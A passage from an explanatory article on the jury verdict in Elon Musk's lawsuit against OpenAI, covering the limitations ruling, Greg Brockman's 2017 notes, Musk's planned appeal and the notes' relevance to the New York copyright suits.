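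The notes might have helped Musk more if he had argued that Brockman's private intentions were hidden from him until the lawsuit. That argument would have suited a fraud claim, since a victim cannot easily discover a lie when the proof is in someone else's private notes. It might not have saved the case, because Musk's suspicions in 2017 might well have led the jury to find that the fraud claims were also filed too late.

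### What the jurors did not decide

The two sides described the verdict differently. Molo called the statute of limitations a "technical" defence and stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", a claim for which he thought his evidence was strong. Savitt told reporters outside the courthouse, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts", and that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization".

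Savitt was right that the jurors had decided a question of fact. They heard Musk explain why he had waited until 2024 to sue, and they rejected his explanation or thought it didn't matter. But they made no finding about whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. A juror could have believed that Altman and Brockman betrayed the charity in 2019 and still voted that Musk sued too late.

The verdict therefore did not settle what Brockman's notes meant. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January that a jury could read them as evidence of an intent to deceive, but no jury ever had to decide whether they showed one. Even if the jurors had gone further down the verdict form, they would have considered charitable trust and unjust enrichment, not whether Brockman lied to Musk in the autumn of 2017, because Musk had withdrawn that question on 24 April.

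One also cannot infer much about the notes from how quickly the jurors finished. They took less than two hours, which was enough time to compare a few dates but not to go through Brockman's entries line by line. Whether they found him convincing or evasive would have made no difference to the result. Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) said the decision had avoided a potentially landmark ruling on whether OpenAI abandoned its non-profit mission.

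### The appeal

Molo told the judge after the verdict, "Our intention is to appeal," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Musk, who had lost more or less on the question of timing, then announced on X that he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

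The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as "a fig leaf". The decision was formally hers because the jury was only advisory, but all nine jurors had agreed with it. She had also rejected two earlier attempts by OpenAI to end the case on the same ground.

In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk said he would appeal because the outcome would create "a precedent to loot charities". A trial verdict doesn't bind other courts, and this one depended on what a particular donor knew. The January ruling is more likely to influence other cases. In it, Gonzalez Rogers accepted that a donor could sue over a charitable trust, even if the donor gave through an intermediary.

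None of these complaints is a strong legal ground for appeal. A court that finds a claim was filed too late doesn't need to decide whether it was otherwise valid, so the jury did nothing wrong by stopping there. Musk would do better to argue that the judge gave jurors the wrong rule about when the three years began, for example by letting them treat the 2019 subsidiary and the 2023 investment as a single breach. Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh but defer heavily to findings of fact. Fortune reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested Musk might have an uphill battle.

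The judge's earlier rulings could make an appeal harder for Musk. She sent the deadline question to trial because she thought reasonable people could disagree about what he knew, and appeals courts rarely overturn a finding on that kind of question. Musk may also have to wait, because a party normally needs a final judgment on every claim before appealing, and in 2025 she postponed his competition-law claims to a later phase. If any of those are still pending, he would need her to enter a separate judgment on the claims he lost to appeal them without waiting.

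An appeals court would be unlikely to rule on the notes. If Musk won the appeal, the usual result would be a new trial on the claims he had kept, where Brockman's intentions would again be a side issue.

### The notes outside Musk's case

The newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York argue that the journal would help a court decide whether training models on their work was fair use or illegal copying, according to Bloomberg Law. Fair use allows some copying without permission, and courts consider, among other factors, whether the copying was commercial or for a non-profit educational purpose.

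The passages Molo read could be relevant to that factor, since they show Brockman, OpenAI's president, hoping for a for-profit company and a personal fortune. But he wrote them in 2017, before OpenAI released any of its well-known language models. Later entries about training data, if there are any, would probably be more useful to the plaintiffs. Brockman kept writing about OpenAI until 2023, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order of 9 March covered only portions of the journal.

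The Oakland verdict doesn't limit how the New York plaintiffs can use those portions, because their claims don't depend on promises to Musk or on when he became suspicious.

The trial also set off political inquiries, though these seem to be mainly about Altman. Tech Brew reported during the trial that the House Oversight Committee had begun a probe in response to allegations discussed in court. Republican attorneys general were calling for the US Securities and Exchange Commission to review Altman's investments. Brockman's 2017 notes would be of little use in that review. If investigators turned to Brockman, they would probably start with OpenAI's deals with companies in which he has a stake.
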